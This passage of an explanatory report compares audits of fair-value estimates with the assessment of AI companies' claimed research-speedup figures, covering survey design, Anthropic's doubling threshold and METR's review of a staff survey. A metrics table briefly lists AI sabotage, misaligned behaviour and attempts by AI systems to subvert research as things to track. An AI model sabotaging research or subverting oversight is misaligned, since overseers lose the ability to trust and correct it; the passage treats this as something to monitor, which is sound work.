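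That argument does not explain every failure, though. In some of the cases that led to PCAOB sanctions, auditors had performed no procedures at all to decide whether significant assumptions were reasonable, which would be inadequate even under a lenient view of evidence. The IFIAR findings also include auditors who did not consider evidence that contradicted management, a failure that has little to do with how uncertain the estimate was.

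### How far audited values differ for the same asset

Hogan and colleagues found a way to check audited values without relying on an inspector's opinion. American property and casualty insurers, which cover things like homes and cars, must disclose the value of each security they own, and many of them own the same securities. If five insurers report the same bond on the same date at $98, $98, $98, $97 and $110, the $110 value stands out.

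The researchers collected about 1.32 million such values from 2012 to 2018 for securities that at least five insurers held. They treated the most common value for each security in each year as the consensus, then measured how far each insurer's value was from it. About a quarter of the values matched the consensus exactly, but 34.6 percent differed from it by more than 5 percent, a gap the researchers think deserves more attention from auditors.

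The average difference across the whole sample was only 0.5 percent of face value because large differences above and below the consensus canceled out. The average difference was 16.2 percent among values above the consensus and 16.8 percent among those below it.

Suppose an insurer owns two bonds that are each worth $100 and reports them at $116 and $84. The total of $200 is correct, so an auditor who checks only the total sees no problem. The insurer then sells the second bond for $100 and books a gain of $16. That gain exists only because the bond was undervalued, and the remaining bond is still overvalued by $16.

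PCAOB inspectors had criticized this kind of check. In their report on KPMG's 2011 inspection, which Hogan and colleagues quote, they noted that the firm had set its threshold for investigating price differences at the portfolio level and therefore missed significant differences in individual securities.

The consensus can be wrong, since five insurers can use the same pricing service and repeat the same mistake. An auditor of one insurer also doesn't know what all the others will report. The sample isn't limited to Level 3, and it leaves out assets that only one or two insurers own, which can't be compared this way and are often the hardest to value. So the study is better evidence that audited values of the same asset vary a lot than that a third of them are wrong.

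It is more informative about which warning signs auditors respond to. Overstatements were considerably larger when insurers had priced a security themselves, and also when they had classified it at a different level from most other holders. Where a security carried one of these signs, insurers with expert auditors had smaller differences. (The researchers counted an auditor as expert if it was one of the Big Four or had the most insurance clients in its local market.)

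Expert auditors did no better when the warning signs came from elsewhere in the company, such as a portfolio that had been heavily overvalued the year before or bias in the insurer's estimate of what it would have to pay on claims. When that estimate was biased, insurers audited by local market leaders had larger differences in their securities than other insurers did. Hogan and colleagues suggest that these auditors may have recognized the problem with the claims estimate and shifted effort to it from the investments.

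That explanation is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. Insurers also choose their auditors, so the experts' better results may partly reflect the kind of company that hires them.

### Auditors and the specialists they rely on

Most auditors are not trained to value a derivative or a private company, so they bring in valuation specialists, usually from their own firm. Griffith and Hammersley (2019) interviewed 28 audit partners and managers and 14 specialists for a preliminary draft, *Division of Labor Between Auditors and Valuation Specialists in Audits of Fair Values*. The specialists did many of the hardest and most important parts of the job, and the auditors then drew the overall conclusion.

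Between those two steps, auditors relayed information back and forth for the specialists and the client, and filtered it on the way. In the final stage of the audit, they edited the specialists' work, deleted material they thought unnecessary as evidence, and set aside some issues the specialists had flagged. The specialists gave the same account and said they deferred to the auditors at the end.

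There can be innocent reasons for this. A specialist may write three pages about a modeling choice that changes the value by $10,000, and the auditor, who knows the materiality threshold, is right to leave it out. But an auditor needs some grasp of valuation to tell which issues are trivial. Suppose a specialist writes that a discount rate is defensible only if the client keeps its largest customer. An auditor who doesn't see why that matters might shorten the note to "discount rate is reasonable", omitting the condition on which the specialist's conclusion depends.

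Auditors and specialists both reported trouble coordinating, differences in perspective and uncertainty about who was responsible for what. These problems could lead auditors to discount a specialist's conclusion or fail to follow up on it. Specialists also complained that clients and their outside valuers produced poor valuations.

The interviews can't show how often an edit changed an audit's outcome, and they describe practice before the PCAOB amended its rules on specialists alongside AS 2501. Griffith and Hammersley expected the amendments to change little because auditors would still draw the conclusions, nobody would require them to learn valuation, and the values would be just as uncertain. They may have been too pessimistic, but their reasoning still applies to any arrangement in which one person understands the model and another signs the report.

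### Two valuations that went badly wrong

Regulators' cases against auditors of estimates tend to involve basic failures. The PCAOB has sanctioned auditors who never tested an assumption, didn't check the data, didn't compare past estimates with later results, or accepted management's statements without corroboration. The two cases below involve larger sums and show how a valuation can look well supported when it isn't.

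Miller Energy, a small oil and gas company in Tennessee, bought properties in Alaska out of a bankruptcy in late 2009. It paid $2.25 million in cash and took on some liabilities, then reported the properties at $480 million. KPMG became its auditor in early 2011 and gave a clean opinion on that year's accounts.

According to the SEC, the company had based much of the value on a reserve report, which estimates how much oil and gas is in the ground and what cash it might produce. The report did not reflect the properties' fair value. The company had also added $110 million of equipment and other fixed assets that the report already included.

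In its August 2017 order, the SEC found that KPMG had not properly assessed the risks of accepting Miller Energy as a client or staffed the audit. The auditors knew facts that should have raised serious doubts about the valuation but didn't deal with them adequately, and they missed the double counting. KPMG paid more than $6.2 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

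The auditors failed most clearly in testing the estimate against contradictory evidence. The recorded value was more than 200 times the cash that Miller Energy had paid. Fair value could exceed the purchase price, because fair value assumes an orderly sale and a bankrupt seller may have had to accept a low offer. But only very strong evidence could have justified so large a difference, and a report prepared for a different kind of measurement was not strong evidence. An earlier auditor had already accepted the number, which may have made it look safer than it was.

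Infinity Q Capital Management, a New York investment firm, used an outside pricing service to value complex derivatives held by a mutual fund and a hedge fund that it managed. The value of these contracts depends on things like how sharply share prices move. In February 2022 the SEC charged the firm's founder, James Velissaris, with overvaluing the funds' assets by more than $1 billion by altering the inputs and manipulating the code that the service used. He pleaded guilty to securities fraud and received a 15-year prison sentence in 2023.

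That case was against the manager, so it doesn't establish whether the auditors did their work properly. But such a scheme undermines the auditor's reliance on outside prices. Auditors give these prices more weight because management didn't produce them, and here management could change the inputs to the calculation. Even a reputable service with correct mathematics would produce a price that was useless as audit evidence if someone had entered the wrong contract terms.

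An auditor can guard against this by getting the signed contracts from the bank on the other side of the trade, instead of from the manager, and comparing their terms with those in the model. This work is dull and easy to skip when the price has a well-known firm's name on it.

### What audits do catch

All this evidence overrepresents audit failures, because when an audit works, management corrects the number before reporting it. For example, investors in the invented fund would never learn that its managers had first wanted a higher value.

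Research on real audits suggests that such corrections do happen and that specialists play a large part in them. Griffith and Hammersley report that Cannon and Bedard found auditors more likely to propose an adjustment when valuation specialists were involved. Glover, Taylor and Wu also found that specialists were critical to proposing adjustments. This may be because specialists more often build an independent estimate, while auditors working alone more often test management's process. Auditors may also call in specialists for the worst valuations, where there is more to correct.

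The longer record also shows improvement. Findings related to estimates fell from 32 percent in IFIAR's 2016 survey to 29 percent in its 2017 survey, according to FM magazine's *Global audit inspection findings show modest improvement*. The rate was 16 percent by 2024 and jumped to 22 percent last year, still well below its 2016 and 2017 levels. The share of audits with a finding of any kind fell from 47 percent in 2014 to 26 percent in 2022, then began rising again. Audit firms and IFIAR have agreed to aim for 24 percent by 2027, which currently looks a long way off.

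The Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade group, makes a different defense. It points out that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong, because an inspector can fault an auditor for gathering too little evidence about a number that was right.

That defense is reasonable for most of a company's accounts, where serious errors tend to come to light. If a company had invented its sales, missing bank receipts or angry customers would probably expose it. The defense is weaker for Level 3 values. A company restates its accounts (corrects figures it has already published) when someone can show that the old number was wrong. But a Level 3 value estimates the price in a hypothetical sale, so people can rarely show that it was wrong. The company can also lower a bad valuation two years later and blame the market, without having to admit that the original was a mistake.

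Audits seem to catch errors that leave evidence, such as faulty arithmetic, wrong contract terms and assumptions that conflict with recorded sales. They are worse at catching an assumption that is merely too favorable.

### Failure patterns to watch for elsewhere

An assessor of a speedup figure could repeat most of these mistakes, and some would be harder to notice than in an audit.

The easiest mistake for an assessor to make is to spend most of the time on the inputs with the most records. A developer can supply large volumes of logs of code, experiments and computing use, and an assessor could check thousands of entries but write only two pages on how long the work would have taken without AI. That would repeat the most common failure in the IFIAR survey. Comparing the hours spent on each input with how much that input can change the result would quickly reveal the problem.

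Sound evidence can also answer the wrong question, as Miller Energy's reserve report did. For example, a careful measurement of how much code an AI model wrote does not show how much faster research went. The assessor should ask what each piece of evidence was made for before checking its accuracy.

An outside evaluator's name on a speedup figure may provide less assurance than it seems to. If the developer chose the projects, extracted the data and filled in the missing values, the developer can determine the result even if the evaluator calculates it correctly. The Infinity Q case suggests tracing at least some inputs to a source the developer doesn't control.

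Average speedups warrant the same suspicion as the insurers' portfolios. If one team overstates its speedup by half and another understates its own by a similar amount, the errors may offset each other in the combined figure until the developer moves staff from the second team to the first, or publishes only the first team's result.

Last year's figure can also bias auditors. The PCAOB worries that they anchor on management's number and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. An assessor who starts from a published speedup of 4 may ask only whether 4 is defensible, even if someone who hadn't seen that figure would have estimated 2. Writing down an estimate before looking at the developer's would help, as would asking what evidence could have changed the answer.

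Finally, the person who signs may not be the one who understands the experiment. A statistician who thinks that a comparison is badly confounded (that something other than AI explains part of the difference) should be able to record that view in the file in their own words. If the signer overrules it, the signer should record why. Someone outside the assessor's firm should read the file afterward, because nearly everything known about how audits of estimates fail comes from people who reviewed completed audits.

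## Deciding what the speedup figure measures

An assessor has to know what the speedup figure is supposed to measure before testing any evidence. Accounting rules define fair value, and the American and international definitions agree. Nobody has issued a comparable definition of speedup.

Under ISAE 3000, the IAASB's general standard for attesting statements other than historical financial accounts, an assessor must decide whether the criteria are suitable before accepting the job. If a recognized body of experts issued the criteria after an open process, the assessor can normally presume they are suitable. If the company wrote its own criteria, the assessor has to judge them on five characteristics. Suppose an AI company wants assurance on the bare statement that AI makes its researchers four times as productive.

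- Relevance: the criteria produce information that helps readers make decisions. A regulator who wants to know how soon more dangerous models will arrive needs the pace of the company's overall progress, which may have risen much less than fourfold.
- Completeness: the criteria leave out nothing that could change those decisions. The statement doesn't reveal whether it counts the hours that staff spend correcting the AI's mistakes.
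- Reliability: different assessors would get reasonably consistent results. Here, one might count lines of code and another might count finished experiments.
- Neutrality: the criteria don't favor a particular answer. This company could pick the team and the month with the best result.
- Understandability: readers can tell what the result means. Many would think that research now goes four times as fast.

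The statement meets none of these criteria. Better drafting would help, but relevance and reliability tend to conflict. Two assessors would agree closely on how many lines of code the company merged, but few readers need to know that. Readers care much more about how much AI has sped up AI progress, and two careful assessors could give very different estimates of it.

### Different numbers from the same week

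Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. Without AI, one experiment takes her 30 hours, 24 to write the code and 6 to plan the experiment and interpret the result. She spends the other 10 hours advising colleagues.

With AI, the code takes 4 hours and the rest still takes 6, so she finishes three experiments in the same 30 hours. One of them is worthless because she missed a mistake in the AI's code. Her manager thinks a sound experiment is worth three times as much as her weekly advice. The company's best model gained 20 points on a capability index this year, compared with 10 last year.

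| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on a fixed task: the code | 24 hours ÷ 4 hours | 6 |
| Time saved on a fixed task: the whole experiment | 30 hours ÷ 10 hours | 3 |
| Value of the experiments | 2 sound ones ÷ 1 | 2 |
| Researcher uplift | (3 + 3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 1) | 1.75 |
| Overall research speedup, if every researcher gains as much | A conversion explained below | About 1.2 |
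| Growth in model capability | 20 points ÷ 10 points | 2 |

A company that wanted to impress customers could truthfully advertise the 6, and one that wanted to reassure a regulator could report the 1.2.

Time saved on a task is the easiest of these to measure, but it doesn't reflect how much of the week the task takes. Researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output, covers the whole week, but someone has to compare the value of different kinds of work to calculate it. If the manager thought her advice was worth as much as a sound experiment, her uplift would be 1.5 instead of 1.75.

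Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's essay on the fourfold Mythos claim, avoids adding up values by using a thought experiment. Imagine that everyone at the company works several times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, but has no AI. How much faster would they have to be for the company to be as productive as it is now? He warns against confusing the answer with three other quantities:

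- How much larger the staff would have to be without AI. A company with four times the people gets less done than one whose people all work four times as fast.
- How much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The researcher would have needed 100 hours to repeat her 40-hour week, a ratio of 2.5, but that includes 30 hours on the worthless experiment.
- The share of the work that AI does. If AI does 90 percent of it, the company is not necessarily ten times as productive.

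Growth in model capability is a different kind of measure because it compares one period with another. The doubling in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example. Like a comparison of code output across years, it doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

### From researcher uplift to overall speedup

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If AI doubles their productivity but the company has no more chips than before, some of the new ideas will wait in a queue. Research therefore speeds up by less than the researcher uplift. Greenblatt suggests this rough formula:

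research speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. If computing power stays the same, the second term equals 1. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. It assumes that researchers can partly make up for scarce computing power, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully. Greenblatt thinks the function is a fair approximation for changes of less than about thirtyfold.

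Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion in July 2026, applied the formula to an uplift of 2.83, which he had derived from Anthropic's code output, and got a speedup of 1.77. A speedup of 2 would require an uplift of about 3.5.

Kwa compared these results with Anthropic's threshold for overall progress, but Greenblatt's formula covers only research into better algorithms. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to training models with more computing power, which researcher uplift does not affect. He therefore calculates the overall speedup by taking two thirds of the research speedup and adding one third. An uplift of 2.83 then gives an overall speedup of only about 1.5, and doubling the overall pace requires an uplift of about 5.3. The same calculation converts the example researcher's uplift of 1.75 into an overall speedup of 1.2.

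Greenblatt considers any exponent on labor from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows how much the exponent matters if experimental computing power stays the same.

| Exponent on labor | Research speedup from an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double the pace of research | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 10.1 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.77 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
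| 0.7 | 2.07 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Other people's conversions differ too. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. She assumes that labor and experimental computing power matter about equally, so she squares those numbers to get an uplift of 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she thinks the necessary uplift might be about 10 after several months at the doubled pace, though she calls this very uncertain.

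As Greenblatt understands it, the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires an uplift of about 8 to double the pace. Anthropic's estimate in the Mythos Preview system card was far higher, at roughly ten times the uplift the company was observing, or about 40 if the observed uplift was 4. Greenblatt thinks an uplift of 40 would far more than double the pace.

Estimates of the researcher uplift needed to double progress therefore range from 3.5 to about 40. A company that could choose its own conversion could report very different overall speedups from the same staff survey, so the criteria should require it to report researcher uplift separately and show the conversion.

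### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic has at least written down which overall speedup would trigger its safety duties. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, AI research crosses the threshold for automation in either of two cases. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires both of these conditions:

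- "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". Anthropic compares this with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and with the fastest extended rate it has observed without them. Progress has to be twice as fast as both.
- "it is plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to" the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to things like more staff or computing power. If the trend continued, it would also have to seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

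A footnote defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold improvement. A doubled pace would then deliver an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in one year. An 18-fold improvement, though twice as large as a ninefold one, would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

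Version 3.0, which took effect in February, was less clear. It referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) noted in its changelog that this could mean either twice the progress in capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, in April, specified progress in capabilities. By Greenblatt's central estimates, doubling researchers' productivity would raise overall progress by only about 30 percent, so the productivity reading would have set a much lower threshold.

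According to Kwa, the Mythos Preview system card described Anthropic as well short of a "sustained" doubling, but the current threshold doesn't specify how long a doubling must last. The policy requires at least three model generations for the earlier rate used as the comparison but sets no minimum for the faster rate, so it isn't clear whether one exceptional quarter would count.

The words "or expect" create another difficulty, because an assessor could check an observed doubling against test results, but an expected doubling is a forecast. In a November 10 filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed from current ones. METR had already concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's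 Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold.

The word "plausible" is also a problem. Two assessors could agree on all the evidence, and even on a 30 percent chance that AI had caused most of the acceleration, yet disagree about whether 30 percent counts as plausible. A low threshold may be sensible for a safety rule meant to give early warning, but assessors would need to know what it is.

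### What a definition has to settle

Any definition of speedup has to specify a baseline. Anthropic's essay gives two for its eightfold rise in code per engineer, 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. Output per engineer was flat through 2024 and rose during 2025, so including 2025 raises the baseline and should reduce the multiple. A comparison with work done without AI needs a baseline too, because "without AI" could mean no AI or only older, weaker models. Greenblatt allows either no AI or only AI from 2020.

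The definition must also say whose work counts. Kwa notes that Anthropic's code figure divides by active contributors, meaning anyone who contributed code in the previous 12 months. If salespeople started writing a little code with AI, they could pull the average down even though the researchers were as fast as before. If occasional contributors stopped, the average could rise without anybody working faster. The company should list the teams it includes and keep the list the same each year, or recalculate the old figure when the list changes.

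A speedup figure can also include the effect of added computing power. Kwa gives the example of a company whose computing power grows eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. By Greenblatt's formula, its research would go about 5.1 times as fast, but AI help would account for a factor of only 2. A government preparing for new capabilities would want the 5.1, while someone asking what AI contributed would want the 2. The company should also say how it treats the chips that run its AI assistants, since those chips might otherwise have run experiments.

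Work that people would not have done without AI is harder to deal with. Anthropic's staff poll left it out, which makes the question clearer but omits some real benefits. Counting such work by the time it would have taken by hand overstates those benefits. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a chart of her project's tasks in one hour, when it would have taken her 20 hours by hand. She would never have spent 20 hours on it, so it is worth less than that to her, but if she chose sensibly, it is worth at least the hour she did spend. Kwa suggests that some of the code people would not have written without AI could be only 5 to 20 percent as valuable as normal code.

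The method of averaging can change the speedup figure as much as any other choice. Suppose two tasks each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, one takes an hour and the other still takes 10, so the speedups are 10 and 1. Their arithmetic mean is 5.5, and their geometric mean, which researchers often use for ratios, is about 3.2. But the total time falls only from 20 hours to 11, a speedup of about 1.8. For a fixed list of tasks, this last figure is the most useful because it measures how much faster the whole list gets done. A median has the further problem of ignoring how large the biggest gains and losses are.

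A workable definition might be "the total useful output of all research staff from July to September, divided by what the same people would have produced in those months with the same computing power and no AI model released after 2022." It would still need rules for valuing useful output and for handling work that staff would not have done without the newer models. But an assessor could tell which evidence was relevant, and a reader could tell that the figure did not measure the speed of AI progress.

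### Reporting observable quantities instead

Another option is to have companies report things they can count instead of a speedup figure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects progress and human oversight.

| Type of metric | What the company would report | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
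| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; comparisons of AI, human and mixed teams; whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; signs of misaligned behavior; the fall in computing power needed for a given performance | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; the role of AI in high-stakes decisions | Answers are subjective |
| Operational records | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Some defects and attempts go unnoticed |
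| Organizational records | Research headcount and the spread of performance; how the company uses computing power; computing's share of research spending; which actions AI systems may take without approval | Numbers can change for reasons other than AI |

Computing's share of research spending shows the appeal of this approach. If the company spends $3 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on salaries and all other research costs, the share is 75 percent. An accountant could check that against invoices and payroll, and wouldn't need to estimate what would have happened without AI. A rising share could mean that AI is replacing human work, but it could also mean that chips have become more expensive or that the company is training larger models.

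The fall in computing power needed to reach a given performance is closer to what readers care about. If a model can reach last year's test score with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. A large and lasting increase in the rate of improvement would be some evidence that AI is speeding up research. Chan and colleagues warn that this measure doesn't separate the possible causes or show whether the best achievable score has risen.

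They recommend combining the metrics, since one can offset the weaknesses of another. They also want governments to set up confidential reporting for the sensitive ones, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals, because competitors could learn a lot from a detailed breakdown of computing use.

The metrics are more reliable than a speedup figure would be, but they can be less relevant. Suppose AI automates nearly all of a company's research except choosing which projects to pursue, which still takes people as long as it always has. Most of the metrics would show extensive automation, but progress might be barely faster. If AI then took over choosing projects, progress could become much faster while the metrics barely changed. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also acknowledge that many of the metrics show automation only after it has happened.

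Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, object that no one can tell from such metrics when to act. It is unclear, for example, whether a rise in computing's share of spending from 75 to 85 percent is dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish several measures of this kind, but neither has proposed a level at which they would trigger limits. The objection is good, though it applies more to how people use the metrics than to the metrics themselves. A regulator could set a trigger for any of them, but would struggle to justify it without some estimate of how the metric relates to the speed of progress, and that estimate would again depend on the counterfactual.

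Some of the 14 metrics also depend on the counterfactual. In the proposed survey, staff would estimate how many hours a week AI tools save them, and the comparison of teams requires people working without AI. The observable metrics make more sense as a supplement to a speedup figure. If a company's claimed speedup doubled but its staff spent their time as before and its algorithms improved no faster, an assessor would have good reason to doubt the claim.

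Companies would collect most of these data themselves, so Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organizations could corroborate the results or collect some of the data, for example by running the staff surveys.

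## Testing figures drawn from staff surveys

A staff survey is the easiest way to produce a speedup figure. Anthropic was already surveying employees about new models when it released Claude 4 in May 2025, and it has done so several times since. Employees supply the answers, but management chooses the question, the respondents and the method of averaging, so an assessor should treat the result as management's estimate. The wording and the averaging are the method, the responses are the data, and the significant assumption is that people can judge how much they would have done without AI.

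### The main surveys

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. On average, they said they used Claude in 59 percent of their daily work and were 50 percent more productive as a result. They put the same figures at 28 percent and 20 percent a year earlier. They also estimated that they would not have done 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work without Claude.

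That last answer affects the productivity figure. Multiplying 59 percent by 27 percent implies that about 16 percent of all their work would not have happened without Claude. Suppose an engineer produces 150 units of output with AI and would have produced 100 without it. If 16 percent of her output is this extra work, it accounts for 24 units. If those units were worthless, her gain would be 26 percent instead of 50. Some of the extra work was clearly useful, such as documentation and testing, so the right deduction is probably smaller, but nobody knows how many respondents had already made a deduction in their answers.

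The fourfold figure comes from the March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. Anthropic first published it in April in the system card for Mythos Preview, as a geometric mean of about 4 with a wide spread of answers. The June essay gave a median of about 4. The geometric mean and the median can both be about 4, and an assessor with the responses could quickly check them.

METR (2026) ran a larger survey outside the AI companies from February to April 2026. The 349 respondents were technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. METR asked them separately how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more their work was worth with it (value). The median answer was 3x for speed but between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question.

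METR explains the gap with the example of someone who uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without it. If she spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on the website, her week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI (120 for the website and 36 for everything else). That is a speedup of 3.9, even if AI did nothing for the rest of her work and few people visit the website.

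### The questionnaire

The assessor should ask for the exact questions and answer options, the survey's title and invitation, and any explanation respondents saw. If two sensible employees could read a question differently and give very different answers, the assessor should record that as a finding.

METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys estimate how long their current tasks would have taken without AI, which overstates the gain. The March poll covered only projects that staff would have worked on regardless. This helps, but a researcher can stay on the same project and still make ten charts that she would never have made by hand.

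One useful test is to ask the same question in two ways and compare the answers. Someone who says they would have needed two months without AI to match last month's value should also say that a month without AI would have produced about half that value. METR asked two questions meant to be equivalent in this way, and the answers differed noticeably. It also found that people preferred different versions of the question, so it may be hard to find one wording that works for a whole company.

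### Who answered

The assessor also needs a list of everyone the company could have surveyed, everyone it invited and everyone who replied. Anthropic got 68 of its 132 responses in August 2025 by posting the survey in internal chat channels. It got the other 64 by messaging 207 people on 20 teams picked for variety, a response rate of 31 percent. The first group has no response rate because nobody knows who saw the posts. Anthropic warns that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to answer.

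Suppose the 64 who replied to a direct message reported an average gain of 50 percent, and the 143 who didn't reply would have reported 20 percent. The average for all 207 would be about 29 percent. An assessor can't assume that the non-respondents gained less, but can check whether they used AI less, because the company has usage logs for everyone. The assessor could also question a random sample of them directly. If respondents used AI much more than their colleagues, the company could not present the result as typical of its staff.

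METR describes its survey participants as a convenience sample and warns of significant selection bias, which is about as much as the data can support. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded, and it paid about 70 percent of participants. The survey would fail this test if METR claimed that it represented technical workers in general.

The list should also record how long each person had used the model. Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview on February 24, according to the AI Futures Project, so people who answered the March poll had used it for five weeks at most. Early impressions were not very reliable. Anthropic followed up several claims, made in the first weeks, that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. It found that each contribution was real but was smaller than people had first thought, or different.

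### Raw responses and exclusions

The assessor should get each response as the employee submitted it, with the time and a record of any later change, rather than just a spreadsheet of final answers. The assessor should then recalculate the published figure.

In a small sample, one answer can change the mean a lot. In Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, the reported gains ranged from 30 to 700 percent. A reader replying to the Redwood Research essay quoted a mean of 152 percent and a median of 100 percent, or multiples of 2.52 and 2. Without the one person who reported 700 percent, the mean multiple would have been about 2.15. The company should have chosen which average to use before it saw the answers, and an assessor who found that it hadn't should report that.

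Exclusions need the same treatment. METR dropped 10 of its original 359 respondents under a published scoring system, which gave points for problems such as impossible time allocations or contradictory answers. When it tried stricter and looser cutoffs, most of the main results held up, but the median for speed could change. The assessor should repeat that exercise and ask when the company wrote its exclusion rules.

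It is harder to decide whether a survey should be anonymous. Anthropic's August 2025 survey was not, and the company acknowledges that staff may have given flattering answers about its own product. Anonymous answers would avoid that, but then nobody could check that the respondents were real employees who had answered once each. The assessor could run the survey, keep the names and give the company only the totals.

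### Earlier rounds

Companies like to show growth, so the assessor should ask for every earlier round of the survey, including any the company never published. Anthropic's surveys would be a poor basis for a trend.

| Survey | Who answered | Speedup reported |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Average of 1.5 |
| September 2025, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Staff chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | Median of 1.25 |
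| Early 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 employees | Median of 2, mean of 2.52 |
| March 2026, on Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | Median of about 4 |

The September result is lower than the August one, even though it comes from heavy users with a newer model. Part of the difference may be that a few very high answers raise an average but not a median. The questions may also have differed. Whatever the reason, a method that can show a fall in a month when the tools improved is weak evidence of how quickly the tools are improving.

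Comparing different kinds of average is also misleading. The reader who quoted the Opus 4.6 survey divided the fourfold figure by 2.52 and concluded that Mythos Preview raised productivity 59 percent more than Opus 4.6 did, but comparing the medians gives 100 percent more.

The PCAOB's test of consistency with the company's other estimates is also useful here. In a February 2026 podcast quoted by the same reader, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said coding models gave "maybe" a 15 to 20 percent total speedup. Staff had just reported a median gain of 100 percent from Opus 4.6. Amodei may have meant the pace of the whole company, but by Greenblatt's conversion even that pace should have risen by about 30 percent. The assessor would therefore want someone at Anthropic to reconcile his figure with the staff's.

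### METR's review of a 16-person survey

In its survey on Opus 4.6, Anthropic also asked the 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. This question was more consequential because Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that catastrophe was very unlikely to result from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. The best models had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on the employees' answers. METR's review of those answers is the closest thing so far to an audit finding on a staff survey.

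METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) rated the survey's sample size a minor issue and its answer options a significant one. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 1 percent would have given the same answers as sixteen who each put it at 45 percent, so the survey could not show that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option below 1 percent, or letting people enter any number.

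The survey's framing was a minor issue. Employees could see from its title and opening statement that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

At first, five of the 16 chose an answer that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more doubtful on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. The larger problem is that Anthropic didn't contact the other 11, so it would have missed any who had misread the question in the opposite direction.

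One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different one, and the risk report said, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But after the follow-up, 15 people had put the chance below 50 percent and one had given no usable answer. METR (2026) listed the miscount as a significant issue in its original review. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text, so it dropped the point from an updated review and published both versions. In a financial audit, outsiders would probably never learn of an error that management fixed in time.

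The miscount is small, and finding it took a reviewer with access to the company's correspondence. A reader of the risk report who checked the system card would have read that five people had changed their minds, when only four had.

In its next survey, Anthropic asked 18 employees about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of being able to after three months of further work on the software around it. Anthropic said it suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as they had last time, but it published them without doing so. Publishing them this way is an improvement, though Anthropic's suspicion rests on the same one-sided follow-up to the earlier survey. In May, Anthropic ran no survey for Claude Opus 4.8 and said it expected to focus on more direct measurements of researcher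 uplift.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report.

Management can publish a correct estimate without an adequate basis for it, just as an audit can be deficient even when the accounts are right. An auditor may still accept the estimate after developing independent evidence, which is roughly what METR did.

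The answer depends on which statement the company asks the assessor to sign. METR's own evidence supports the statement "the risk from this model is very low", but not "our survey establishes that the risk from this model is very low". If the assessor signs the first statement and the company publishes only that, readers may assume the survey was good enough, and the company may reuse the survey for the next model.

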